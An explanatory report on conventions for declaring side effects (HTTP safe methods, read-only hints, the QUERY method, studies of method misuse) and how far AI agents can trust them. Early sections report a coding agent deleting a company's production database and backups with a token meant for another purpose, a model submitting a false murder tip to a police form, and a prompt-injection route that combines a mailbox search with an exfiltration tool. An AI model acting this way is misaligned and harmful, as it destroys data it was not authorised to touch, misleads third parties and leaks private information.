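# Conventions for declaring side effects in software, and how far AI agents can rely on them

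## What a side effect is and how software declares one

A side effect is a change that a call makes to anything outside its own return value, such as stored data, money or messages sent. For example, a function that charges a credit card has a side effect, while one that only adds two numbers and returns the sum does not. A caller usually cannot see the code behind an operation (one callable unit of an interface), so programmers have devised declarations, which are marks that indicate whether or how an operation has side effects. Examples include the web's GET and POST methods, fields in interface descriptions, types and command-line flags. Browsers, caches and web crawlers have depended on declarations for decades. AI agents, in which a language model chooses calls and a surrounding program carries them out, now encounter the same declarations, often on tools they have never used.

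PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to one such call. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it hit a barrier. It then deleted the production database and the backups in a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* shows the request, a POST whose body began with `mutation { volumeDelete`.

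Even someone who had never seen Railway's interface could find three signs in that line that the request might change data. POST is the web's method for requests that may change something, `mutation` is the keyword for writes in the query language GraphQL, and the name contains the word "delete". The agent had good reason to expect a write, and by its own later account it did, but it guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". A model's explanation of its own past call is weak evidence of what produced the call, but nothing in the request contradicts this one. The three signs did not indicate which data the deletion would reach or whether anyone could recover it.

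### Which changes count

Taken literally, the definition of a side effect covers nearly every call. Even reading a web page changes a disk somewhere, because the server adds a line to its access log. The HTTP specification, which governs requests on the web, therefore judges a request by what the caller asked for. In the passage that the software consultancy thoughtbot quotes, the log line does not make a request unsafe, even if the log fills up and crashes the server. A click on an advertisement is also safe, even though it charges the advertiser's account. The caller requested neither effect and "cannot be held accountable" for them. In this sense, a read-only request makes no change that the caller would count as a change of state.

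The advertiser would count the charge for a click as a side effect, even though the reader was only looking something up. Kyle Rose, writing to a web-standards mailing list, noted that "state-changing side effects" could easily be taken to include logs. He also saw why the specification had adopted the caller's view, because the caller presumably has no way to tell what the server is doing, whereas the server has that information or could get it.

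Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) had to define side effects in code for *CAREFUL-Bench*, a benchmark of how agents call functions. They ran each of 128 functions in simulated services, such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account, and classified it as a write if it changed the service's state. The result depends on which parts of the state are compared, and they excluded four items. One was a price quote that `get_flight_cost` stores and `book_flight` later uses. If they had included it, checking the price of a flight would have counted as a write. They put `cd`, the command that moves the user to another directory, in a separate column because it changes only a hidden variable that the original benchmark's checker never compares.

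A sent email is a difficult case because most of the change happens outside the sender's mailbox, which only gains a message. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) nevertheless puts the tool that sends email in the most serious class, because the recipients have read the message. The paper draws the line for that class "by consequence, not by mechanism".

### Read-only, idempotent, reversible, harmless

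Read-only, idempotent, reversible and harmless are different properties that get mixed up. Read-only is defined above. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. It is reversible if the caller can afterwards restore the earlier state with its own calls, and harmless if it leaves nobody worse off. The operations below have some of these properties but not others.

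| Operation | Read-only | Idempotent | Reversible | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a mailbox | yes | yes | nothing to undo | not always |
| Delete the only copy of a file | no | yes | no | rarely |
| Create a private calendar event | no | no | yes | usually |
| Take a shop's website offline | no | yes | yes | no |
| Email a test message to oneself | no | no | no | yes |

The mailbox search is the least obvious row. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, uses `search_emails` as its example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. If the same session also contains a tool that sends data out and a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, the attacker can use the search to fetch private data and the other tool to steal it, even though the search itself changes nothing.

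Even formal work can confuse read-only actions with idempotent ones. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes, the first of which, "Idempotent", contains actions that leave the world unmodified, such as reading a file or querying a database. But the formula it gives for the class, that doing the action twice equals doing it once, also fits deleting a file. MDN's reference page *Safe (HTTP Methods)* correctly states that all safe methods (those defined as essentially read-only) are idempotent, but that DELETE is idempotent and not safe. Knowing that an operation is idempotent helps an agent decide whether to retry a call after a lost connection, but not whether to make the call in the first place.

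Whether an action counts as reversible depends on who must be able to undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use the definition from classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions: an action is reversible if some further sequence restores the initial state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) is stricter and requires the program running the agent to be able to restore the state by itself. Deleting a file from a remote store that the program does not control fails that test, even if the store's owner keeps backups. Zhai and colleagues add a middle class, "compensable", for actions that have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as a booking that the customer can cancel for a fee. They count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* counts it as irreversible.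 For an agent deciding whether to send an email, the stricter reading seems better, because a correction does not erase what recipients learned from the first message.

None of this measures harm, since a reversible action can do damage and an irreversible one may be harmless. POLAR, a guard that vets an agent's calls, scores each planned recovery path from 0 to 1. A step with an exact inverse scores high, one with a burdensome remedy scores lower, and one that reaches the outside world scores 0. The path gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Kang and colleagues warn that the number reflects recoverability, "not overall action safety". Taking the shop offline would score high on such a scale because switching it back on is an exact inverse, but the score would not count the customers who left in the meantime. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running agents' calls as transactions, separates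 local changes, which the system can roll back, from messages and other effects that it may be unable to recall once released. It does not assume that all effects of the second kind are dangerous.

"Destructive" is even vaguer. It covers changes that cannot be undone and changes that remove or overwrite something, and people disagree about particular cases. For CAREFUL-Bench, two humans and two language models labeled the functions independently, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. The two humans disagreed with the two models on three writes: overwriting a file's contents, removing an empty directory, and filing a support ticket. Comparing states before and after a call could show whether a function wrote anything, but not whether the write was destructive.

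An instruction to avoid "destructive" actions can leave unclear which actions it forbids. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model used a form on a Philadelphia police site to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to submit nothing destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A tip form adds a record and deletes nothing. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it, but the police still objected strongly.

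### Custom, claim and check

An agent rarely observes any of these properties directly. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a paper on tool interfaces, points out that two interfaces to the same system can show different distinctions to the same agent. The information an interface shows may rest on convention, the provider's claim, or an automated check.

A custom is a habit that developers share but nothing enforces. An early version of the HTTP specification, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, calls it a "convention" that GET should only retrieve, and says that nobody can ensure it. MDN explains that web server software cannot enforce the rule because only the application behind it determines what a GET does. Names like `volumeDelete` are also customs. Every operation needs a name and every web request needs a method, so the presence of either does not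 show that anyone thought about side effects when choosing it.

A claim is a provider's written statement about one particular operation. Google Cloud documents a field in which a developer records whether a method is side-effect-free, idempotent or neither. The Model Context Protocol's counterpart is a field named `readOnlyHint`. When there is a claim, someone has at least considered the operation's effects. But a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete the user's files, as the protocol's own blog post acknowledges. Claims can also understate a tool's safeguards. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), which includes a census of such fields, notes that tools may discard duplicate requests internally without declaring this in any field.

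The third grade is a property that a machine checks. In a language with effect types, the compiler rejects a function that writes to disk if its type rules that out. A read-only credential makes every write fail, whatever the caller intended. Mechanisms like these, which make a declaration true, are called enforcement. The lack of enforcement was decisive in the PocketOS case. The agent used a token that, by the published account, someone had created only for adding custom domains. Only custom limited the token to that purpose, so it could also be used to delete a volume.

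Testing is a weaker kind of check. For CAREFUL-Bench, Kovalenko and Redchych drew on thousands of logged conversations and aimed for 20 successful trial calls per function. They describe what they learned about repeated calls as "evidence of idempotence rather than a proof", because they sampled states rather than testing every one. A function that writes only on the last day of the month could pass. Enforcement is also limited, because it covers only the effects it was built to track. For example, a credential that blocks writes to a mailbox doesn't control where search results from that mailbox are sent.

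### A declaration as evidence

Short of enforcement, a declaration is evidence, like a label on a bottle. How far it should move an agent depends on how much more often the label appears on bottles that match it than on bottles that do not. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Write W for "the call changes state", R for "the call is read-only" and D for "the operation carries a read-only mark":

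P(W | D) / P(R | D) = [P(W) / P(R)] × [P(D | W) / P(D | R)]

The first factor on the right comes from the prior, which here is the probability the agent gives to a side effect before it has looked at the mark or seen the tool run. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often state-changing operations carry the mark divided by how often read-only ones do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the operations in an unfamiliar interface change state, so the prior odds that an operation writes are 2 to 3. Suppose also that providers mark 80% of the read-only operations as read-only, and mistakenly mark 5% of the state-changing ones the same way. The likelihood ratio for a marked operation is then 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. The posterior odds that it writes are 2/3 × 1/16 = 1/24, which is a 4% chance.

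A missing read-only mark is also evidence that an operation writes. With the same numbers, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, which raises the chance of a write from 40% to about 76%. But if providers marked only one read-only operation in ten, the ratio would be 0.95/0.90, and a missing mark would barely raise the chance above 40%.

The grades of declaration differ in this ratio. Enforcement pushes P(D | W) toward zero for the effects it covers, so the posterior is low even when the prior is high. If a dishonest provider puts the mark on everything, the ratio is 1 and the agent is left with its prior. Customs and honest claims lie in between, and finding out where requires counting how often real software breaks them.

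The likelihood ratios for two marks on one operation can't be multiplied as if the marks were independent. A developer who wrongly believes that a call is read-only will probably both choose GET and tick the read-only field, and software may generate the second mark from the first. The second ratio therefore has to be computed given the first mark, and may be close to 1.

An agent that acts on such odds can miss a write, by treating a call that changes state as read-only, or raise a false alarm, by treating a read-only call as one that changes state. POST calls are prone to false alarms because developers also use POST for lookups; the IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft internet standard, proposes a separate, explicitly safe method for these. At the 4% of the invented example, an agent that always goes ahead will miss one write in 25 calls, and an agent that always stops to ask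 will raise 24 false alarms in the same 25. A false alarm usually leads to a question and some waiting, while the damage from a missed write can range from a stray log entry to the loss of a database.

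## Safe methods in HTTP

Every HTTP request starts with a method, so an agent that calls a web API always has at least this one declaration. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) sets out the current rules for methods. It is RFC 9110, one of the numbered documents, called RFCs, in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards.

### The definition, clause by clause

Under RFC 9110, a method is safe if its "defined semantics are essentially read-only". This definition covers what the method means, not what a particular server does when it receives a request. If a site deletes a customer record in response to a GET, GET is still a safe method, and the site has violated the RFC. GET is therefore safe by definition, and an agent can't infer from that alone what the code behind a given URL does.

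By definition, a client using a safe method "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the origin server (the server responsible for the resource, not a cache along the way). Reasonable use of a safe method should also not cause "harm, loss of property, or unusual burden". The word "reasonable" presumably allows a server's operator to object to a client that sends the same GET request a million times.

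Under HTTP's definition of safe methods, a client is not accountable for side effects it did not request, such as log entries and advertising charges. But the side effects are no less likely as a result. Even if an agent is not to blame, its GET request can still delete a record.

The owner of the URL, in turn, is responsible for ensuring that safe methods don't trigger unsafe actions. Fielding gives the example of content-editing software with addresses like `page?do=delete`, where a parameter selects the action. If the action is unsafe, the owner "MUST disable or disallow that action" when the request uses a safe method. In IETF documents, a capitalized MUST is an absolute requirement. RFC 2616, the version in force in 2005, had only a "SHOULD NOT" against using GET for anything but retrieval, and developers took advantage of the weaker wording.

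RFC 9110 defines four methods as safe: GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. A later standard added QUERY.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | the current content of a resource | yes | yes |
| HEAD | the headers that GET would return, without the content | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | which methods and options the resource supports | yes | yes |
| TRACE | an echo of the request, for testing | yes | yes |
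| QUERY | the result of a query in the request body | yes | yes |
| PUT | to create or replace a resource with the content sent | no | yes |
| DELETE | to remove a resource | no | yes |
| POST | whatever processing the resource defines | no | no |
| CONNECT | a tunnel to another server | no | no |

IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) is an official list with "Safe" and "Idempotent" columns, where an agent can look up rarer methods instead of guessing. A "yes" under "Safe" means that the client is asking for no change, but a "no" means only that the method comes without that promise.

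### Hard cases

A rough test for whether a caller "requested" a change is whether they would complain if it didn't happen. A caller wouldn't complain if a page's view counter failed to go up, so a GET that increments the counter is safe, as is one that adds a line to a log.

A metered call, where the API's owner charges the caller for each request, also passes this test, since a customer wouldn't complain if the charge were missing. But the definition also requires that the caller not expect the effect, and a caller who has read the price list expects the charge even without requesting it. A fraction of a cent for one lookup hardly counts as a loss of property, but a bill of thousands of dollars from a loop clearly does. Both use GET, so the agent has to get the price from another source.

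A site that logs users out on a GET request breaks the rule that GET must be safe, though the practice is common. Ending the session is the change the user asked for, and someone who clicked "log out" on a shared computer and stayed logged in would have good reason to complain. The damage is usually small because the user can log in again, but an agent given a live session and no password cannot.

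An emailed link that confirms an address when clicked also breaks the rule that GET requests be safe, because the purpose of the click is to confirm the address. A site can comply by having the link open a page with a button that sends a POST request.

Single-use tokens, such as those in password-reset links, are harder to classify. The caller requests only the reset form, so using up the token is an unrequested effect that resembles writing an access log entry. But it causes harm if a program opens the link before the user does, because the link then no longer works for the user. A site can avoid this by using up the token only when the user submits the form.

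### What relies on the rule

RFC 9110 distinguishes safe methods from unsafe ones so that crawlers and prefetching can work "without fear of causing harm". A crawler follows links to build a search index, and a prefetcher loads linked pages before anyone clicks, both without a person approving each request. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, content that a site serves only in response to POST needs an equivalent URL that responds to GET before it can appear in search results.

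Caches also rely on GET being safe. A cache can answer a repeated GET from its stored copy, and the origin server may never receive the request. If a GET has a side effect, that effect can therefore happen too rarely as well as too often. Fielding does not allow a cache to answer a new POST with the stored response to an earlier one, because POST is potentially unsafe.

The HTTP method also affects how browsers handle retries, as the file-storage company Dropbox illustrated with a web form in a 2015 post about its API. If the connection fails, a browser can resend a form that uses GET without knowing what the form does, but it asks the user before resending a POST.

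### Google Web Accelerator

In the spring of 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program meant to make pages load faster by prefetching the content behind links. Within days, users of Backpack, an online organizer from 37signals, reported that their pages had disappeared. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, traced the losses to the accelerator, which had been following links such as "delete this".

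Developers had often put an "Are you sure?" dialog on such links, but the dialog was a script that ran when someone clicked, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking. Passwords didn't stop it either, because it ran on the user's own computer with the logged-in user's access. In the comments under the post, one reader reported losing sales leads from a company database. Another could no longer use webmail, because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

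It is not clear what made the program fetch a link. Some commenters could get it to fetch only links that the site had marked for prefetching or links they had hovered over. Another tried it on pages with delete links that used GET, and lost nothing. 37signals protected itself by refusing requests whose header identified them as prefetches.

People disagreed about who was at fault. The developer Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that the IETF's definition of "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued in the comments that many developers had counted a login page as such a reason, because until then it had kept automated programs out. Ryan Tomayko replied that deleting by GET, like building a site for one company's browser, would always limit which programs could use the site. The programmer Ian Bicking blamed Google,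 noting that Mozilla's browser prefetched pages only where a site had opted in. He also observed that a later version of the accelerator no longer prefetched links with parameters after a question mark. Google stopped developing the accelerator in early 2008, according to Labnol's *Google Chrome Gets a Web Accelerator*.

Tomayko was right about the standard, but Hansson's point is more useful for predicting what a link will do. Crawlers had been following links on the public web for years, so a link that deleted something would probably have been triggered early and fixed by its owner. Links behind a login had gone through no such filtering. The rule that GET is safe held fairly well on public pages, but Google also applied it to logged-in pages, where it held much less well. An AI agent working in a user's logged-in browser is in the same position as the accelerator, and should trust GET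 less than a crawler can on the open web.

### Mail scanners and one-click unsubscribing

Mailing lists had a similar problem with anti-spam software. An email can carry a List-Unsubscribe header with a web address that removes the recipient from the list. Anti-spam software often fetches every web address in a message's headers to check it, and this removed people from lists they hadn't asked to leave. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that the sender has no mechanical way to tell such a fetch from a real request.

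Senders responded by adding a landing page with a confirmation button that a person would press but a scanner would not. But mail providers also wanted to unsubscribe users automatically, for instance when they reported a message as junk, and the providers' software could not be expected to handle each sender's confirmation page.

RFC 8058 solves this by keeping the same address and changing the method. The sender adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, containing the fixed text `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. When the user asks to unsubscribe, the mail provider sends a POST with that text to the address, and the sender removes the user at once. A GET to the same address can still lead to the confirmation page. The provider must not send the POST without the user's consent, but the RFC does not specify how to obtain it.

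Several smaller rules guard against abuse. The sender must sign both headers cryptographically. The address should contain an identifier that is hard to forge, so outsiders can't unsubscribe people by guessing. The text of the POST is fixed because an attacker who could choose it might use a victim's mail provider to fill in forms on other sites. The sender must not answer with a redirect, partly because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs, which would remove the signal the scheme depends on.

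The scheme works because scanners fetch with GET and do not send POST requests, but it covers only the header. Spam Resource's *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* (2022) described security software that triggered one-click unsubscribes by following every link in the body of a message. The post expressed doubt that this happened in the millions, but mentioned clients who became angry when their own chief executive stopped receiving the company's mail. It advised that one click "should really be two click".

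### GET as a security boundary

An attacker can deliberately exploit the same gap that caused the accidents with Backpack and the mailing lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CWE-650, *Trusting HTTP Permission Methods on the Server Side*, which describes a server whose protection relies on GET requests never changing anything. For example, an administrator might try to give some users read-only access by blocking POST, PUT and DELETE. If the application also accepts deletions by GET, those users can still delete data.

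MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as "High". It calls GET requests that modify resources "a common practice" among web services but gives no count. It recommends setting permissions on each resource rather than on the HTTP method.

A proxy that lets an agent send only GET requests reliably blocks every POST, but the agent may still be able to change data. That depends on whether the application's developers kept GET requests from changing data. A read-only credential is a much better safeguard because the server itself checks it.

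### Reads that travel by POST

Developers also use POST for calls that only read, usually because the parameters are too large for a GET. A GET has no usable body, so its parameters must fit in the URL or a header, where Dropbox found that most clients and servers accept no more than 2 to 8 kilobytes. Dropbox's `/delta` call changed nothing on the server, but its parameters sometimes exceeded that limit. Dropbox decided that reworking the call to fit HTTP wasn't worth the effort and switched it to POST.

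The company wrote in its post that HTTP ties together two unrelated properties, whether a call modifies state and whether it has a request body. It proposed separating them by defining for each API function whether it modifies state. The server would accept GET for small reads and POST for any call.

Dropbox went further in the next version of its API, announcing that most endpoints would "always use HTTP POST, including those that return structured data", with GET kept for cases like bulk downloads where caching helps. On the company's forum, Dropbox staff acknowledged that this gave up two advantages of GET, which is safe to retry and is what developers expect for a call without side effects. They doubted that safe retries mattered much in practice. Pot, in *Dropbox starts using POST, and why this is poor API design*, had already criticized the original switch while granting that the size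 limit was a common problem.

Query size is one reason to use POST. Fielding also allows it when a query contains sensitive data, because URLs tend to end up in logs and bookmarks.

Bayes' rule shows how POST becomes weaker evidence of a write as more reads use it. Suppose that in the invented interface from before, where 40% of operations change state, all of those operations use POST. If one read in ten also uses POST, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, and seeing POST raises the chance of a write from 40% to 87%. If nine reads in ten use POST, as they might in an API designed like Dropbox's, the ratio is 1/0.9 and the chance rises only to 43%. POST is then nearly worthless as a warning, and an agent that asks before every POST will mostly be asking about lookups. A GET in the same API is still good evidence of a read.

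### The QUERY method

The IETF had tried to mark harmless POSTs before. *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998) defined a header that a server could use to indicate that repeating a request was safe. Because the header came with the response, it could help an agent decide whether to repeat a request, but not whether to make it the first time. The IETF reclassified the document as historic in 2021.

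In *SEARCH method*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Reschke instead proposed a method that is safe by definition and has a body. He noted that one of the most frequently asked questions on the programming site Stack Overflow was whether one can send a GET with a body. The eventual result was QUERY, which the IETF published as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) calls it the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

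In the IETF's example of a QUERY request, a client searches a feed by sending `q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published` in the body to `/feed`. The same search sent as a POST differs only in the first word, the method name. However, only someone who knows the particular server can tell that the POST is a harmless search. QUERY declares the request safe, so caches can store the response and clients can retry after a lost connection.

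The final text defines QUERY as safe "with regard to the target resource". This qualification means a server may store the query or its results and return an address for them, such as `/contacts/stored-results/17`, for the client to fetch later with GET. A safe QUERY can therefore create something new on the server, much as a GET can add to a log, but it must not change the contacts themselves.

For an agent, QUERY should be stronger evidence than GET that a request only reads data, though nobody has measured this yet. Developers had a practical reason to misuse GET, because an ordinary link can't send any other method. They have no comparable reason to delete things with QUERY, which offers little over POST except the promise that the request is safe and idempotent. A developer who chooses QUERY has therefore probably thought about side effects.

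QUERY could also make POST more informative, because once a service has moved its large reads to QUERY, the remaining POSTs are more likely to be writes. An agent can check whether a resource supports QUERY by sending OPTIONS, itself a safe method, and reading the `Allow` header of the reply. It can also try a QUERY, which a server that does not support the method can refuse with an error. Even where QUERY is supported, some reads may still use POST, and on a service without it POST is as ambiguous as before.

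The body of a QUERY request can still contain an instruction to change data. One of the formats in the IETF's examples is SQL, the standard database language, which has commands for deleting rows as well as selecting them. If a carelessly written server passed the text straight to a database account with write access, the request could delete rows even though QUERY is defined as safe. `page?do=delete` could delete data in 2005 for the same reason. The method and the instruction are in different parts of the request, and only the server can make sure that they agree.

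## How often web APIs break the rule on safe methods

An agent that relies on the HTTP method to detect writes will miss a GET that changes data and wrongly flag a POST that only looks something up. Most studies count both cases together as "wrong" methods, along with minor errors such as updating a record with POST instead of PUT. The rates they report can therefore be far higher than the share of GET operations that write.

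### The CRUDinfer benchmark

The most useful recent count is a by-product of a testing tool. In *CRUDinfer*, Pasqua, Corradini and colleagues (2026) sorted web API operations by whether they create, read, update or delete stored records (CRUD). By common practice, POST creates, GET reads, PUT or PATCH updates, and DELETE deletes. The researchers counted any other pairing as a wrong method.

The benchmark has 13 APIs with 395 operations. Six of the APIs came from earlier research on testing. The other seven were the first that the researchers could get working among the most-starred results of a GitHub search. One of the researchers and an outside web developer independently read the source code to decide what each operation does, and a third expert settled their disagreements. Most other counts rely on documentation or URLs, which may not match what the code does.

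In all, 90 of the 395 operations (22.8%) had the wrong method:

| What the operation does | Operations | Wrong method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a record | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Read a record | 183 | 68 | 37.2% |
| Read a list of records | 83 | 10 | 12.0% |
| Update a record | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Delete a record | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| None of these, such as logging in | 6 | – | – |

Of the 90 uses of a wrong method, 78 are reads that don't use GET. These depart from common practice but don't break HTTP's rule on safe methods. Only the other 12, which are writes, could break it, and only if they use GET.

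### What a method predicts

The table doesn't give the method that each mismatched operation used, but its counts limit how many writes can use GET. The figures here exclude the six operations that fit none of the four kinds. Of the 266 reads, 188 use GET and 78 use other methods. Of the 123 writes, 111 use the method that common practice prescribes, which is never GET, so at most 12 use GET. The benchmark therefore has between 188 and 200 GET operations, of which at most 12 (6%) are writes. Of the 189 to 201 operations that use other methods, 78 (about 40%) are reads.

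The first limit can be lowered slightly, because the paper elsewhere mentions a POST that deletes users in one of the APIs, an online shop called Ecommerce MVC. This must be the only deletion with a wrong method in the table, so none of the 30 deletions uses GET, and at most 11 of the 199 GET operations (5.5%) are writes. Pasqua and colleagues call deletion by GET "a common anti-pattern", but their benchmark contains no case of it. Ten of the 11 remaining candidates are updates, where POST is a more likely mistake than GET, so the true share is probably well below 5.5%.

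In this benchmark, 123 operations write and 266 read, so the prior chance that an operation writes is 32%. At most 11 of the writes (9%) use GET, compared with 188 of the reads (71%). By Bayes' rule, seeing GET lowers the chance of a write to 5.5% at most, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/8 or less. Seeing any other method raises the chance to about 60%, with a ratio only a little above 3, because 29% of the reads also use methods other than GET. GET is therefore considerably stronger evidence of a read than any other method is of a write.

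The 60% figure also combines POST with other methods that differ from it greatly. If the 78 mismatched reads all use POST, which seems likely, then the benchmark has between 133 and 143 POST operations known to be reads or writes, and more than half of them are reads. Nearly all the PUT, PATCH and DELETE operations would then be writes. An agent should therefore treat POST separately from those three methods.

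Several things could make these figures wrong for other APIs:

- Each operation has a single label. If a GET returns a customer's record and also emails the customer, the annotators could reasonably have called it a read. The count covers the main purpose of an operation, and the number of GET operations with some extra side effect could be higher.
- Pasqua and colleagues left out several APIs that had only reads, all of them with the correct method, because their tool would have found these too easy. They kept just one API of this kind. This raises the rate of mismatches above what a neutral sample would have given.
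- Some of the GitHub projects are demonstrations, and two, OWASP crAPI and DVAPI ("Damn Vulnerable API"), are insecure on purpose so that people can practice attacks on them.
- The team corrected logical errors in the code of some projects before testing them.

### How much one API contributes

The paper doesn't break the mismatches down by API, but ohsome, a service that computes statistics from OpenStreetMap data, is large enough to account for most of them. It supplies 122 of the 395 operations. According to ohsome's *API Endpoints*, callers can send the same kinds of query by GET or POST, and POST mostly makes sense when the query contains the outlines of areas. HeiGIT's *How to become ohsome part 7*, a tutorial from the service's makers, shows a POST request that gets the total perimeter of the residential buildings in a rectangle without changing anything on the server.

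If half of Ohsome's 122 operations are POST versions of queries that also exist as GETs, Ohsome would account for 61 of the 78 mismatched reads. The other twelve APIs would then have 29 mismatches in 273 operations, or 10.6%, compared with 22.8% in the full benchmark. Reads would make up 12% or 13% of their non-GET operations, compared with 40% in the full benchmark. The upper limit for writes among GETs would rise from 5.5% to 8%, because excluding Ohsome also removes many GETs that only read data.

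So the false-alarm figure depends heavily on whether the sample includes a service like Ohsome, while the figure for missed writes depends on it much less. An agent should expect many harmless POSTs when using a search or statistics service, and far fewer when using a typical business application.

### Finding out by calling

Pasqua and colleagues built CRUDinfer to discover what an operation does without seeing its code. The tool starts from the API's OpenAPI description, a machine-readable file that lists the operations with their inputs and outputs, and provisionally assumes that each method means what it should. It then checks each assumption with a fixed sequence of calls:

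- For a read, it lists the records, performs the suspected read twice, and lists the records again. The two answers have to agree, and the number of records has to stay the same.
- For a creation, it lists the records, creates one, reads it back, and lists the records again. The second list has to be one longer.
- For an update, it lists the records, changes one, reads it back, and lists them again. The new values have to appear without changing the number of records.
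- For a deletion, it lists the records, deletes one, tries to delete the same one again, and lists what is left. The second deletion has to fail, and the list has to be one shorter.

Where the API has no operation for listing records, the tool uses shorter versions of these sequences. When a sequence fails, the tool tries other input values, then looks for a hint in what happened (an "update" that added a record is probably a creation), and finally tries the sequences for the other kinds of operation. It uses each operation whose behavior it has confirmed to test the rest, and it leaves an operation unlabeled if nothing fits.

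The tool's labels were correct 95% of the time (a precision of 0.95), and it found the correct label for about two thirds of the operations (a recall of 0.65). Pasqua and colleagues preferred high precision to high recall because a wrong label can hide a mismatch, while a developer who sees that a label is missing at least knows to check the operation. Results varied a lot between APIs. On OWASP crAPI, precision was 0.62 and recall was 0.21.

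Some of the errors are missed writes. In Movie Ticket Booking, another of the benchmark's APIs, deletions return a success code even when there is nothing left to delete. The second deletion in the test therefore never failed, so the tool could not confirm that the operation deletes. In many cases it then labeled the operation a read, because the tool had already deleted all the records and every further call looked like reading an empty list.

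Even without such errors, an agent could rarely use this method on a live system. CRUDinfer identifies a delete operation by deleting something with it, and the researchers reset each API before every run. The test for reads checks only records of the type that the operation returns, so an operation that reads a user's record and also charges the user's card would pass as a read.

### Checkers that only read the description

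Checking an API's OpenAPI description for mismatches is safer than calling the API. The tool *RESTRuler* (Bogner, Kotstein and colleagues, 2024) does this with fixed rules, and its makers ran it on more than 2,300 public descriptions. When Pasqua and colleagues ran it on their 13 APIs, it found one of the 90 mismatches, the POST that deletes users.

One reason is that the tool has only two rules about CRUD, one for misuse of GET and one for misuse of POST. Another, which applies to any checker that never calls the API, is that a fault in the code may not show in the description, as Sahin and Arcuri (2026) point out in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*. A checker can flag a GET that declares the status code 201, which means "created". But if a GET creates records and its developer declares the ordinary code 200, the description looks fine.

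Sahin and Arcuri wrote nine checks that call an API and ran them on 36 real APIs, after an automated testing tool had found working inputs. The checks found 166 faults. One check looks for a record that still exists after a successful DELETE, and another looks for a change that goes through even though the server reported an error. None of the nine tests whether a GET leaves data unchanged, so the fault count can't show how often GETs are unsafe. But Sahin and Arcuri have seen APIs in which a GET wrongly creates records that later calls depend on, so they keep the earlier GET requests when they shorten a test.

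Descriptions contain useful evidence for a reader with fewer fixed rules. As a baseline, Pasqua and colleagues used a language model from GPT4All, a collection of models that people can run on their own computers. From each description, they gave it an operation's path, method, name, inputs and outputs, and had it classify the operation as create, read, update, delete or other. Its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.99. A simpler baseline, which compared the words in the description with the CRUD verbs, had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.84.

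Assuming that every operation does what its method indicates would have been right for 299 of the 389 CRUD operations, or 77%, so the language model's 83% is only a modest gain. Its overall accuracy of 0.82 implies about 70 wrong or missing labels among the 395 operations. Even if all of these were among the 90 operations with misleading methods, the model would still have labeled about 20 of those correctly, compared with one for RESTRuler. Current models would probably do better.

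The baseline model also did worse than average on Ohsome. CRUDinfer's precision there was 47% higher than the model's, and since precision can't exceed 1, the model's was at most 0.68. Ohsome only lets users query and extract existing data, so the model must have misclassified many reads as other operations. The most likely cause is that these reads use POST, which supports the guess that Ohsome accounts for a large share of the mismatches.

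Combining the two approaches by having CRUDinfer test the language model's labels gave high precision, up 15% relative to the model alone, but recall fell by a third. The comparison suggests that an agent that cannot test anything should read the whole description, including names and outputs, and treat the HTTP method as one clue.

### Sites that answer a GET like a POST

*When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) measured how often ordinary websites accept a GET in place of a POST. A crawler visited 10,000 of the most popular sites without logging in, filled in forms, clicked buttons, and recorded the resulting POST requests. A second program moved each request's parameters from the body into the URL and resent the request as a GET.

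A page that ignores its parameters returns the same response to every request, so the program also sent a GET without parameters as a control. A request counted only if the GET with parameters produced a response equivalent to the POST's and the control did not. Without the control, the number of apparent matches would have more than doubled.

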